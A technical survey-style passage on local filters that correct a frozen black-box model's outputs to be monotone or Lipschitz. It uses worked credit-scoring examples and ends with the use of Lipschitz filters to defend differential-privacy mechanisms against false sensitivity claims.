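# Enforcing monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds on the outputs of a frozen model

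## What it means to wrap a frozen model in a filter

A filter is a program that sits between a trained model and its users and corrects the model's outputs to obey a rule that the model itself may break. The model is frozen, so its weights don't change. One such rule is monotonicity, which means that a higher input never gives a lower output. Another is the Lipschitz condition, which limits the change in output to a fixed multiple of the change in input. The idea comes from theoretical computer science. *Property-Preserving Data Reconstruction* (Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues, 2007) placed a filter between an algorithm and a noisy data set, such as a list of numbers that should be sorted but is slightly out of order. The same constructions apply to a model because it returns a value for each input, just as a data set returns a value for each index.

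Suppose, for example, that a bank rates loan applicants with an outside vendor's model, and can only submit applications and read the scores. For some applicants, the score falls when the income on the form rises. This is worse than an ordinary error because applicants can find it and act on it. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) describes a similar problem with late payments, where a longer delay can earn a higher score than a shorter one, giving customers who are a little late a reason to wait.

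Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, argues that a regulated score must be exactly monotone for every input, however accurate it is on validation data. Tan also reads two pieces of US supervisory guidance, SR 11-7 and OCC 2011-12, as requiring monotonicity. That reading may be too strong, since Tan's introduction describes the guidance as calling for conceptual soundness and explainability, with monotonicity as one standard way to provide them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) adds insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support to the fields where regulation imposes such constraints.

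The usual approach is to build the property into the model. In the credit pipelines that Tan describes, no hand-made feature ever falls as a customer's exposure rises, and the output of the trees never falls as any feature rises, so the whole pipeline is monotone. *SMiLE* (2025) offers a training method with guarantees for monotonicity, fairness and robustness. Both approaches produce a new model, which the bank cannot make. It also cannot inspect the old model's weights, and verifying the property from the weights is computationally hard for neural networks in general, so its remaining option is to wrap the old model in a filter.

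### Monotone and Lipschitz functions

Write f for the base model, the frozen model whose outputs need correcting, and g for the function that the filter computes. An input x is a list of numbers, one for each feature. The function g is monotone if

g(x) ≤ g(y) whenever x ≤ y,

where x ≤ y means that every coordinate of x is at most the matching coordinate of y. Many pairs are not comparable under this order. An applicant with a higher income but a shorter employment history is neither above nor below the other applicant, and monotonicity places no condition on their two scores.

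The filter's designer chooses the order, which in practice seldom covers all the features. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) splits the input into constrained features and the rest, and compares two inputs only if they agree on the rest. For the bank, these could be two applications that differ only in income. A feature that ought to lower the score, such as the number of missed payments, enters with its sign reversed. An order can also relate different features to each other. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* compares payments 30–59 days late with payments 60–89 days late, and requires the longer delay to count at least as heavily against the customer.

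For the Lipschitz condition the choice is a distance d. The function g is L-Lipschitz if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for all x and y.

How much a Lipschitz bound L lets the score change depends on how we measure the distance between inputs. *Limitations of Local Filters of Lipschitz and Monotone Functions* (Awasthi, Jha and colleagues, 2014) uses the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes in all coordinates. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) allows any graph on the inputs and counts the steps on the shortest path. If two features each move by 1, the ℓ1 distance is 2, the Euclidean distance is about 1.41, and the largest single change is 1, so the score can change by up to 2L, about 1.41L or L. The units of each feature also matter. A raise of 1,000 is a distance of 1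 if income is recorded in thousands, but a distance of 1,000 if it is recorded in single units.

### Why correcting one output at a time fails

A base model with four possible inputs, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and outputs 0, 3, 1 and 4 is not monotone, because the output drops from 3 to 1 between inputs 1 and 2. Those two inputs form a violated pair. Neither output violates monotonicity by itself, since the 3 would be fine if the next output were at least 3, and the 1 would be fine if the previous output were at most 1. Monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds are both conditions on pairs of inputs and their outputs, so a program that receives one output at a time has no pair to check.

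Following Ailon and colleagues, we call a user's request to the filter a query and the filter's own calls to the base model lookups. A filter that leaves every already monotone model unchanged cannot repair any other model if its only lookup for each query is at the queried input x. A model that returns the constant v everywhere is monotone, so when the lookup at x returns v, the filter must return v too. This holds for every x and v, so the filter always returns the base model's output f(x). Constant functions are also Lipschitz, so the same argument rules out a one-lookup filter that enforces a Lipschitz bound and leaves models that already satisfy it unchanged.

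Prior knowledge about the model allows a workaround. *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (2026) takes a function on data sets that exceeds some monotone function by at most γ, and makes it monotone by adding γ times the size of the set. When a set grows by at least one element, the approximation error can lower the difference between the two values by at most γ, while the added term raises it by at least γ. In the four-point example, f lies at most 2 above the monotone sequence 0, 1, 1, 4. Adding 2x gives 0, 5, 5, 10, which is monotone, but the last output has moved from 4 to 10. For the Lipschitz property, Awasthi and colleagues note that dividing a function by its known Lipschitz constant ℓ makes it 1-Lipschitz. Here ℓ is 3, and the outputs shrink to 0, 1, 1/3 and 4/3. Both methods alter outputs that needed no correction, and both require a bound on how far the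 model violates the desired property, which a bank using a vendor's model does not have.

Extra lookups do not help if the filter works out each answer in isolation. Suppose a filter looks up x and a few random smaller inputs, then returns the largest value it finds. On query 2 it happens to sample input 0, finds the values 1 and 0, and returns 1. On query 1 it finds and returns 3. Each answer is a sensible attempt at a monotone correction, but the output drops from 3 to 1 as the input rises from 1 to 2, which breaks monotonicity. Saks and Seshadhri, in *Local Property Reconstruction and Monotonicity*, describe the same problem in a faster and more careful scheme, where the sample for one query misses a point whose value the filter returns unchanged on a later query.

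An obvious fix is to have the filter store its earlier answers and keep new ones consistent with them. When a new query x arrives, the filter finds the largest earlier answer at an input below x and the smallest earlier answer at an input above x, and moves f(x) just far enough to lie between them. A consistent value always exists, since the earlier answers are themselves in order. But the result now depends on the order of the queries. If users query the four inputs in ascending order, the answers, listed by input, are 0, 3, 3, 4, because the 3 at input 1 pushes up the answer at input 2. If they query in descending order, the answers are 0, 1, 1, 4, because the 1 at input 2 pulls down the answer at input 1. Clamping for the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 has the same problem. Ascending queries give 0, 1, 1, 2 and descending queries give 2, 3, 3, 4, so the answers differ at all four inputs.

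For a lender, this would make an applicant's score depend on who applied earlier. Saks and Seshadhri also raise two engineering objections: the filter has to store every past query and answer, and copies of it cannot run in parallel without communicating. Their remedy is the local filter, which draws a random string, the seed, before the first query. After that, its answer depends only on the base model, the seed and the input x, so all copies with the same seed compute the same function g, regardless of the order of queries.

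A fixed seed alone does not make g monotone, though. The sampling filter above is also a fixed function once its random choices are fixed, and that function can still have violated pairs. The construction has to guarantee that all the answers under one seed, including those nobody has requested yet, form a monotone function. One way is to keep the clamping rule and use the seed to determine an imaginary order of queries that is the same for every user. Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2020) build their filter this way in *Black-box Methods for Restoring Monotonicity*.

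### Two ideal repairs

If lookups cost nothing, both problems have exact solutions that involve no seed and no memory. The monotone envelope is

g(x) = max of f(y) over all y ≤ x.

The function g is monotone because, if x ≤ x′, every y ≤ x also satisfies y ≤ x′. The maximum for x′ therefore includes all the values in the maximum for x, so g(x) ≤ g(x′). Since y = x is among the candidates, g is never below f. It is also the smallest monotone function with this property. If h is monotone and h ≥ f, then h(x) ≥ h(y) ≥ f(y) for every y ≤ x, so h(x) ≥ g(x).

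The Lipschitz repair is

g(x) = min over all y of f(y) + L · d(x, y).

One can picture a cone with slope L standing on every point of the graph of f, with g as the lower edge of all the cones. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. For any x, x′ and y, d(x, y) ≤ d(x′, y) + d(x, x′). Multiply by L and add f(y) to both sides:

f(y) + L · d(x, y) ≤ f(y) + L · d(x′, y) + L · d(x, x′).

Taking the minimum over y on each side gives g(x) ≤ g(x′) + L · d(x, x′). Swapping x and x′ gives the reverse bound, so g(x) and g(x′) differ by at most L · d(x, x′).

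Gutev (2020), in *Lipschitz Extensions and Approximations*, traces this formula to Felix Hausdorff, who published it in 1919 and credited Moritz Pasch. Gutev also shows that g is the greatest L-Lipschitz function that nowhere exceeds f. On an infinite domain, the minimum becomes an infimum, and the formula can return minus infinity unless f is bounded below. The common name "Lipschitz extension" belongs to a closely related result by McShane and Whitney from the 1930s, which takes a function that is already L-Lipschitz on part of the domain and extends it to the rest with the same L. In the four-point example, the outputs at inputs 0 and 2 are compatible with L = 1, and extending from those two points alone gives the same g.

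Each repair has a counterpart that shifts outputs in the opposite direction. The counterpart for monotonicity takes the minimum of f(y) over all y ≥ x, and the one for the Lipschitz condition takes the maximum of f(y) − L · d(x, y) over all y. With L = 1, the outputs for the four inputs are as follows.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model f | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Monotone envelope | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
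| Mirror image of the envelope | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Lipschitz extension | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mirror image of the extension | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The extension at input 3, for example, is the smallest of 0 + 3, 3 + 2, 1 + 1 and 4 + 0, which is 2. The rows also match the earlier clamping results, where ascending queries produced the monotone envelope and the Lipschitz extension, and descending queries produced their mirror images. So in this small case, the query order determined which of two legitimate repairs the filter produced.

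Both formulas can require too many lookups to be practical. The envelope at x needs a lookup at every input below x, which for the highest input means the entire domain, and the Lipschitz formula needs one at every input in the domain for each query. For the direct approach with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, Gergatsouli and colleagues calculate that a grid of (d/ε)^d points is sufficient if the filter may lose at most ε of the average output. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is already 10^20 points. Computing the whole table in advance still requires all of these lookups before the first query.

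The bank's problem is much easier than that. The output has to be monotone only in income, so every other feature keeps its value and 100 income levels require at most 100 lookups per applicant. A continuous income can first be rounded down to the nearest level. Rounding preserves order and therefore monotonicity, but it introduces jumps that would break a Lipschitz bound. With k constrained features at 100 levels each, the number of lookups grows to 100^k. The Lipschitz formula needs fewer lookups when the outputs lie between 0 and a known r, because an input farther than r/L from x contributes at least r to the minimum and can be skipped. In many dimensions, the remaining neighbourhood is still large.

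### How to judge a filter

No single measure can rank these constructions. For example, a filter that returns 50 for every applicant is monotone and Lipschitz and needs no lookups, but it is useless. The four measures that matter are the scope of the guarantee, faithfulness to the base model, the number of lookups per query, and the access that the filter needs.

Faithfulness has several competing definitions. Lange and colleagues measure either the share of inputs whose output changes (ℓ0 distance) or the average size of the change (ℓ1 distance). In the table, the Lipschitz extension changes two of the four outputs by 2 each. The sequence 1, 2, 2, 3, halfway between the extension and its mirror image, is also 1-Lipschitz and has the same average change, but it changes all four outputs by 1 each. Whether it is better to change a few applicants' outputs a lot or everyone's a little is not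 a mathematical question. No repair can change fewer than two outputs, because the pairs 0–1 and 2–3 both violate the bound and share no input. A filter is distance-respecting if its total change is within a constant factor of the minimum possible. For Lange and colleagues' filters, that factor is 2.

Weaker standards are common because they let filters use less computation. Some require only that g equal f whenever f already has the property, and Awasthi and colleagues relax even this by allowing an error of at most a at each input. Neither standard limits how much a filter may change a model that has even one violated pair. Gergatsouli and colleagues require that the average output fall by no more than ε. This suits their setting, where f is the quality of an algorithm's solution and a higher value is better. It suits a credit score less well. The monotone envelope in the table meets this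 requirement while raising the average output from 2 to 2.5, an increase that a lender would count as an error.

The number of lookups is usually the main limit on a filter, because each lookup is a full run of the base model. A filter can often stay more faithful to the base model by making more lookups, as Ailon and colleagues expected from the start, but for models with many constrained features, some guarantees require any filter to make exponentially many.

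There are three levels of access to a frozen model. The bank has the first, black-box access, which means it sees only the model's outputs. The second adds data, either a sample of realistic inputs, perhaps with the true outcomes, or a known distribution of inputs, as Gergatsouli and colleagues assume. The third is access to the weights, which makes it possible to prove properties of the base model itself. A method that needs the weights can't be used on a model available only through a closed commercial interface.

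Scope is the measure that most needs precise wording, because a filter has two guarantees, one about the property and one about faithfulness, and they can differ in strength. Saks and Seshadhri require that g be monotone for every seed, and that g be close to f with high probability over the choice of seed. An unlucky seed can therefore put g far from f, but g will still be monotone. An earlier version of their definition let the property fail for a few seeds, and they changed it after a referee's question. Lange and colleagues accept that weaker form. With n values per feature and d features, the chance of drawing a seed for which their guarantee fails is at most n^(−d), or one in 10,000 for n = 100 and d = 2. A bad seed is unlikely, but it stays in use for every query until someone replaces it, and it can't be detected from individual answers.

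A probabilistic guarantee can also apply to each input separately. Awasthi and colleagues' definition requires that, for each x, the answer is close to f(x) with high probability when f already has the property. They point out that this is weaker than a guarantee about all inputs at once. With 1,000 inputs and a 1% chance of failure at each, every possible seed could produce ten bad answers. Image classification uses a different form of per-input certificate, in which a proof typically covers one picture and its close neighbours, and the next picture needs a new proof.

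Guarantees that hold on average over data are the weakest. Gergatsouli and colleagues define marginal monotonicity, which requires only that the average output rise with the value of a feature. If a rise in income moves half of all applicants from a score of 50 to 70 and the other half from 60 to 50, the average rises from 55 to 60. The marginal condition holds, even though half the applicants lose ten points by earning more.

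## Restoring monotonicity with queries alone

### Filters that change few outputs

The earliest filters for monotonicity were designed to keep as many of the original outputs as possible. Ailon and colleagues began with a single feature that has n levels and measured a repair by the number of levels whose output it changes. With high probability, their filter changes at most slightly more than twice the minimum number of outputs needed to restore monotonicity, however users choose their queries. It makes O(log² n · log log n) lookups per query, where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. Another version makes only O(log n) lookups per query but may change up to O(log n) times the minimum number of outputs.

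The filter rejects the output at level i if about half or more of the outputs in some interval starting or ending at i are out of order with f(i). The outputs it keeps are in order with one another. Suppose that i < j but f(i) > f(j). Each output between levels i and j is either below f(i), and so out of order with it, or at least f(i), and so above f(j) and out of order with that. Therefore f(i) or f(j) is out of order with at least half the outputs in the interval, and the filter rejects it.

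Checking every interval would take too many lookups, so the filter samples outputs from about log n intervals of increasing length. A level that passes this check keeps its output. For a level that fails, the filter searches for a nearby interval with enough passing levels, takes the median of some of their outputs, and uses it to set one value for the whole interval. The filter has to store that value and keep all later answers consistent with it.

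Suppose the bank has five income bands, with outputs 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. Bands 2 and 3 are out of order, and so are bands 4 and 5. A repair has to change at least two outputs, one in each pair. The test rejects all four bands, because one conflict in an interval of two levels is already half, and accepts only band 1. A filter that gave each rejected band the output of the nearest accepted band below it would return 0.2 for everyone. That changes four outputs, only twice the minimum, but it lowers the top band from 0.7 to 0.2. The number of changes is a poor measure for scores, where the size of a change matters, though it makes sense for corrupted entries in a database.

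Saks and Seshadhri start from this nearest-survivor rule. Finding the nearest survivor exactly can take many lookups, so their filter searches a random sample of the levels at or below x that is more likely to include levels near x. To keep answers from different samples consistent, the filter removes certain levels from the samples, so that a higher query never relies on a lower level than a lower query does. Sometimes it has to remove x from the sample drawn for x, which can change an output that needed no correction. Much of the difficulty is in keeping such cases rare.

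The resulting filter is local, so it needs no stored answers. The bank can also use it to estimate how far the vendor's model is from monotone, by running the filter on a random sample of inputs and counting how often its answer differs from the model's output. The estimate holds to within the factor by which the filter may exceed the minimum number of changes.

On a grid of d features with n levels each, the filter takes time (log n + 1)^O(d) per query, in the form that Awasthi and colleagues give. Locality reduces the guaranteed faithfulness, since the filter may change up to 2^O(d²) times the minimum number of outputs, compared with 2^O(d) times for the older filter. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the factor for five features would be 2^25, or about 33 million. The bound would then be trivial unless fewer than one output in 33 million needed changing.

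### Visiting the inputs in random order

Gergatsouli and colleagues require only that the average output fall by no more than ε, which leads to a much simpler filter. They assume that outputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the distribution of inputs is known.

The filter first makes the domain finite. With one feature, it cuts the feature's range into m = 1/ε bands of equal probability and draws one random point from each. An input in band i gets the model's output at the point from band i − 1, and an input in the lowest band gets 0. With ε = 0.01, an applicant in the 60th of 100 income bands gets the score of the point drawn from the 59th. The shift discards only the outputs of the top band, which holds 1% of the probability, so the average output falls by at most ε.

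With the shift, the filter never uses the output of a higher input, which matters for the feasibility condition discussed below. The shift is an odd choice for a credit score, because the poorest 1% of applicants all score zero. A bank that does not need the condition could instead use the point from the applicant's own band, which leaves the mean unchanged on average over the random draws.

The filter now has a list of m equally likely outputs, and the seed determines a random order in which to visit them. At each band, the filter assigns the median of three numbers: the model's output f, the value L already assigned to the nearest visited band below, and the value H already assigned to the nearest visited band above. L is −∞ if no band below has been visited, and H is ∞ if no band above has been visited. For the five income bands and the order 3, 5, 2, 4, 1, the visits go as follows.

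| Band visited | f | L | H | Assigned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | −∞ | ∞ | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | ∞ | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The results by band are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7. The method gives a monotone result for every visiting order and every model because each new value lies between those of its visited neighbours, as with clamping in the previous section.

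The filter needs only three of the five lookups to answer a query about band 4 alone: bands 3, 5 and 4. The lookup at band 3 sets a lower bound of 0.4, after which nothing below band 3 can affect band 4. The lookup at band 5 sets an upper bound of 0.7. Band 2 is next in the order, but the filter skips it because it lies below band 3, and then looks up band 4 itself.

Suppose there are m bands. Each relevant visit shrinks the interval of bands that can still matter, and the next relevant band is equally likely to be anywhere in this interval. Half the time it falls in the middle half, and the filter can then discard at least a quarter of the remaining bands. This can happen only about log m times before a single band is left, and Gergatsouli and colleagues show that O(log(m/δ)) lookups are enough with probability at least 1 − δ. To guarantee a limit on lookups, the filter stops after O(log(m/ε))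 of them and gives every band still in the interval the lowest value allowed there. All queries in that interval stop at the same point, so the answers remain consistent, and the average falls by at most ε.

A query at x needs to look up band j only if the seed puts j ahead of x and of every band between them, which has probability 1/(|x − j| + 1). Adding up these probabilities for 100 bands gives an average of 7.5 lookups per query and 8.0 for a query in the middle, compared with up to 100 for the monotone envelope. The bands to look up depend on the order and on x, but not on the model's outputs, so the filter can also send all its lookups at once.

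### Why the average survives

In the example, the average output falls from 0.56 to 0.48, but other orders raise it. Within each violated pair, the band that the filter visits first keeps its output and the other band takes the same value. The 120 orders produce four possible results, each from 30 orders.

| Bands visited first in their pairs | Result | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.64 |
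| 2 and 5 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.48 |

The mean of the four averages is 0.56, exactly the model's own.

Gergatsouli and colleagues prove this in general by reducing the problem to outputs of 0 and 1. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, they replace every output with 1 if it exceeds t and with 0 otherwise. The median rule only compares outputs, so the filter gives the same result whether it applies the rule before or after this replacement. An output between 0 and 1 equals the share of thresholds in that range that lie below it. Therefore, if the filter preserves the average for every list of zeros and ones, it also preserves the average of the original outputs.

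When all outputs are 0 or 1, starting at a band with output 0 sets every lower band to 0, and starting at a band with output 1 sets every higher band to 1. In a violated pair, band x has output 1 and a higher band y has output 0. If the filter starts at y, the output at x becomes 0 and the total falls by one. If it starts at x, the output at y becomes 1 and the total rises by one. The two starts are equally likely, so the expected losses and gains cancel for every violated pair. The remaining bands form a shorter list in random order, and the same argument applies to them.

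However, the guarantee holds only on average over seeds, and a bank deploys only one seed. Suppose there are 100 bands, and the model returns 1 for the lowest and 0 for the rest. For 99% of seeds, the filter starts at another band and gives every applicant 0. For the other 1%, it starts at the lowest band, and the model's single bad output gives every applicant a perfect score of 1. The average over seeds is 0.01, the same as the model's average.

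Before deployment, the bank can compare the filter's scores with the model's on a sample of inputs and draw another seed if they differ too much. This is safe because the result is monotone for every seed. The bank can also run several seeds and average their answers. An average of monotone functions is monotone, but running more seeds multiplies the number of lookups. In the five-band example, averaging over all orders gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8.

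Preserving the average also depends on the bands being equally likely. If nine times as many applicants fall in band 3 as in band 2, the model's average over those two bands is 0.42, but the filter's is still 0.5. The proof of monotonicity does not use the distribution, so if the designer gets the distribution wrong, the filter's output is still monotone but less faithful to the model.

### Limiting the size of the changes

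Some later filters also bound the distance from the model. *Properly learning monotone functions via local correction* (Lange, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) gives one for yes/no outputs, such as approve and reject. The filter looks for an approval at x and a rejection at a higher input y, swaps the two outputs, and repeats until no such pair is left.

A swap never increases the number of outputs that disagree with a monotone function h. Since h is monotone, it cannot approve x and reject y. If h gives both the same answer, it disagrees with one of the two outputs before the swap and one after. If h rejects x and approves y, the swap removes both disagreements. The repaired function g is therefore at least as close to h as the model was, and by the triangle inequality g changes at most twice as many outputs as h does. Swaps also preserve the number of approvals, so in the 100-band example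 the single 1 moves to the top band, which changes two outputs when changing one would have been enough.

The filter works in rounds so that it can answer one query without carrying out every swap. In each round it pairs up violated inputs until no further pair is possible, using a method that finds an input's partner by examining only nearby inputs. If the pairs are chosen arbitrarily, the number of rounds can grow in proportion to the length of the longest ascending chain of inputs. If the filter swaps only pairs that are far apart in the order, each round halves the greatest distance between violated inputs, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with that length.

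*Agnostic proper learning of monotone functions* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2023) extends the method to outputs between −1 and 1. If some monotone function is within an average distance α of the model, the filter changes the outputs by at most 2α + 3ε on average. The average change is a better measure for scores than the number of outputs changed, because a model whose outputs alternate between 0.50 and 0.49 needs changes at about half its inputs, but the average change can be as small as 0.005. The guarantee, including monotonicity, can fail with probability N^(−10) on a domain of N inputs.

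The number of lookups is (Δ log N)^O(log c · log(1/ε)), where c is the length of the longest chain and no input has more than Δ others above it or below it. With a single feature, Δ is N − 1, so the bound is worse than looking up every band. The method saves lookups only on large domains where each input is comparable with relatively few others. For the bank's income bands, the random order needs far fewer lookups.

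### Several features

Gergatsouli and colleagues extend their filter to d features by repairing one feature at a time. They start with f₀ = f and get f₁ by applying the one-feature filter along the first feature for every fixed combination of the others. Repairing f₁ along the second feature gives f₂, and so on up to f_d. However, repairing the second feature could make the function non-monotone in the first again.

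To prevent this, the filter uses the same bands, random points and visiting order for every combination of the other features. Suppose the output already never falls as income rises, and the filter now repairs length of employment. Take two groups of applicants, one with a higher income than the other. Before this repair, the richer group's output is at least as high at each length of employment. The median of f, L and H never falls when any of the three rises, so the richer group also gets at least as high a value at each visit, and the output still never falls with income after the last one.

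This would fail if the lengths of employment were visited in a different order for each group. If both groups have outputs 0.6 and 0.4 at two lengths, starting at the first gives 0.6 at both and starting at the second gives 0.4 at both, so the richer group could end up with the lower scores.

Each value of f_d requires O(log(d/ε)) values of the function before it, each of which requires O(log(d/ε)) values of the one before that, and so on. The total is O(log(d/ε))^d lookups, which grows exponentially in d. Gergatsouli and colleagues also prove that filters of this kind cannot avoid exponential growth. The following table uses ε = 0.01, so each feature has 100d bands. The third column evaluates the formula with base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant. The fourth gives the average number of lookups for a random query and random orders, from the same calculation that gave 7.5 for one feature.

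| Features d | Bands per feature | (log₂(d/ε))^d | Average lookups | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 58 | 78 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 557 | 887 | 27 million |
| 5 | 500 | 58,000 | 135,000 | 3.1 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.7 × 10^9 | 6.1 × 10^10 | 10^30 |

Only the features that must be monotone count towards d. A bank can run a small scoring model 78 times per applicant, and perhaps 887 times, but not 61 billion times.

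With several features, the bound on the average also requires the features to be statistically independent. Income and length of employment are not, and few real applications would meet this condition. In the published version, Gergatsouli and colleagues call independence crucial to their results and know of no nontrivial way to remove it, though they say the results tolerate some noise in the distribution. As with one feature, the corrected output is monotone even when the condition fails.

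### The feasibility condition

Gergatsouli and colleagues also require the filter to be feasible, meaning that its output at x may not exceed the highest model output at any input y ≤ x. They have optimization problems in mind, such as the knapsack problem, in which an algorithm selects the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. If a heuristic finds a better selection for a limit of 10 kg than for 12 kg, the 10 kg selection also fits within the 12 kg limit, so the filter may output its value for 12 kg. A value higher than any the heuristic found for limits up to 12 kg might not be achievable.

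Without this condition, a filter could trivially solve the problem by returning 1 for every input, with no lookups. The monotone envelope is the highest feasible function because it returns the best output among inputs at or below x. The median rule is feasible because it raises an output only to L, a value it has already assigned to a lower input.

For a predictor, the condition makes sense if the output represents something still available at higher inputs. Suppose a model returns the largest loan that a lender's checks support. If the checks support 10,000 for one applicant, the lender can defend offering 10,000 to another who is at least as strong on every feature, but nothing yet supports 12,000. Gergatsouli and colleagues' conference slides give another example, choosing the size of a neural network. More layers should reduce the error, and if they don't, the designer can use the smaller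 network.

An estimated probability of repayment is different. If the model underrates applicants on low incomes, its highest output for any input at or below x may be too low, and there is no reason to treat it as a ceiling. The condition is then a cautious policy that caps each applicant's score at the highest the model has given to anyone no stronger. A lender might want that, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

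### Monotone only on average

Gergatsouli and colleagues avoid the exponential cost by weakening the property to k-marginal monotonicity. A function is k-marginally monotone if, for every set of at most k features, its average output given the values of those features is monotone in those values. The marginal monotonicity of the previous section is the case k = 1, and k = d gives full monotonicity.

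Even when k = d − 1, a k-marginally monotone score can fall for many applicants when they gain a feature. Suppose a score depends on whether an applicant owns a home, has a steady job and has a guarantor, and all eight combinations are equally common. The score is 0.5 for an applicant with none of these features, 0.4 with one, 0.7 with two and 0.6 with all three. For any two features, the score averaged over the third is 0.45 with neither, 0.55 with one and 0.65 with both. For any single feature, the score averaged over the other two is 0.5 without it and 0.6 with it. The score is therefore 2-marginally monotone, but six of the 12 ways to gain exactly one feature lower it by 0.1.

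The property also depends on who applies. If nobody in a new group of applicants has a guarantor, the averages for the other two features become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, which are out of order, even though the model and the filter have not changed.

For k = 1, the filter estimates the average output for each band of each feature by sampling. If the average falls from one band to the next, the filter treats inputs in the higher band as if they were in the lower one. If the averages are exact, each replacement can only raise the overall average, and it removes one band, so the process ends after at most d(m − 1) replacements for m bands per feature. Larger k requires rules for combinations of bands, which the filter applies in sequence. Sampling error leaves small violations, which the filter removes by subtracting a small amount that is larger for lower bands.

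Enforcing the weaker property takes (d/ε)^O(k) lookups, which is polynomial in d for a fixed k. More precisely, the bound is d^(2k+6)/ε^(2k+3), up to logarithmic factors. For ten features, ε = 0.1 and k = 1, that is 10^13 lookups. The formula for full monotonicity with the same d and ε, (log₂ 100)^10, gives about 170 million per query. If the bank stores the replacement rules, it makes the 10^13 lookups only once, and each applicant then needs a single lookup. Ignoring the hidden constants in both bounds, the weaker property requires fewer total lookups after about 60,000 applicants.

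## Lipschitz filters for untrusted queries to private data

The first local Lipschitz filters were designed to protect private records. Suppose a hospital holds patient data that outside researchers want to analyse but may not see. A researcher sends a program to the hospital's data curator, who runs it on the records and returns the result plus random noise. The researcher may keep the code secret, for instance to hide the analysis from competitors, so the curator has only black-box access. Here the program is the base model f, and the entire data set is a single input x. Unlike the bank's vendor, who made honest mistakes, this researcher may have written f to reveal someone's record.

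### How a false claim exposes one person

The input x is a data set, which may have one yes/no entry per patient or, more generally, a count for each type of person. Two data sets are neighbours if one entry differs by 1. If f is c-Lipschitz, its outputs on neighbouring data sets differ by at most c. If f counts the patients with diabetes, c is 1.

The usual standard of protection is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result. A randomized mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring data sets x and x′ and every set S of possible results,

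Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ = 0, this is called pure differential privacy. If ε is also 0.1, changing one record can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely.

The Laplace mechanism achieves this by adding noise with density e^(−|y|/b)/(2b), where b = c/ε. For neighbours x and x′, the densities of any result differ by a factor of at most e^(|f(x) − f(x′)|/b), which is at most e^(c/b) = e^ε because |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most c. The proof depends on c being a true Lipschitz constant of f, but the curator has no evidence of this beyond the researcher's claim.

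Lange and colleagues show how to exploit this. The researcher submits a program that returns 10/ε if a particular patient has some illness and 0 otherwise, and claims that c = 1. With ε = 0.1, the program returns 100 or 0, and the noise has scale 10. The researcher concludes that the patient is ill if the result is above 50, and is wrong only if the noise shifts the result by more than 50 toward the other value, which has probability e^(−5)/2, or about 0.3%. The probability densities of the noisy result in the two cases can differ by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, although the curator promised a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.105.

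False claims about a function's Lipschitz constant can be honest mistakes. Lange and colleagues cite earlier work that found underestimated Lipschitz constants in privacy software, even for functions as simple as sums. Checking a claim is NP-hard when the program is given as a circuit.

Jha and Raskhodnikova, in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy* (2011), compare several other defences. One system, PINQ, restricts the language researchers can program in, which excludes many legitimate analyses. Another accepts any program but uses its declared output range as the Lipschitz constant, so a count that could range from 0 to a million would get a million times the necessary noise. The curator could also add noise to each entry of x separately, publish the results and let researchers compute whatever they like, but the errors accumulate. In a sum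 of 10,000 noisy counts, the typical error is about 100 times what it would be if noise were added once, to the total.

### Putting a filter before the noise

Jha and Raskhodnikova solve this by running the program behind a Lipschitz filter. The curator divides f by the claimed constant c, passes the result through the filter, which enforces a Lipschitz constant of 1, multiplies the answer by c, and adds Laplace noise of scale c/ε. If the claim is true, the filter changes nothing and the researcher gets the same accuracy as from a trusting curator. If the claim is false, the filtered function g still changes by at most c between neighbouring data sets, so the noise is sufficient. In the attack above, the filter brings the two possible outputs to within 1 of each other. If illness and health were equally likely beforehand, the researcher's best guess is right at most 52.4% of the time, down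 from 99.7%.

The filter must be local even though the curator submits only one query, the real data set x. The clamping filter from the first section, which adjusts each answer to fit the earlier ones, would return f(x) unchanged because there are no earlier answers. Privacy depends on how much g(x) differs from the answer the filter would have given for a neighbouring data set, which nobody submits. A local filter fixes the whole function g using only f and the seed, so the researcher could have computed g without the hospital's help. The records determine only the point x at which the curator evaluates g, and the noise hides that point.

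### A filter built on a binary tree

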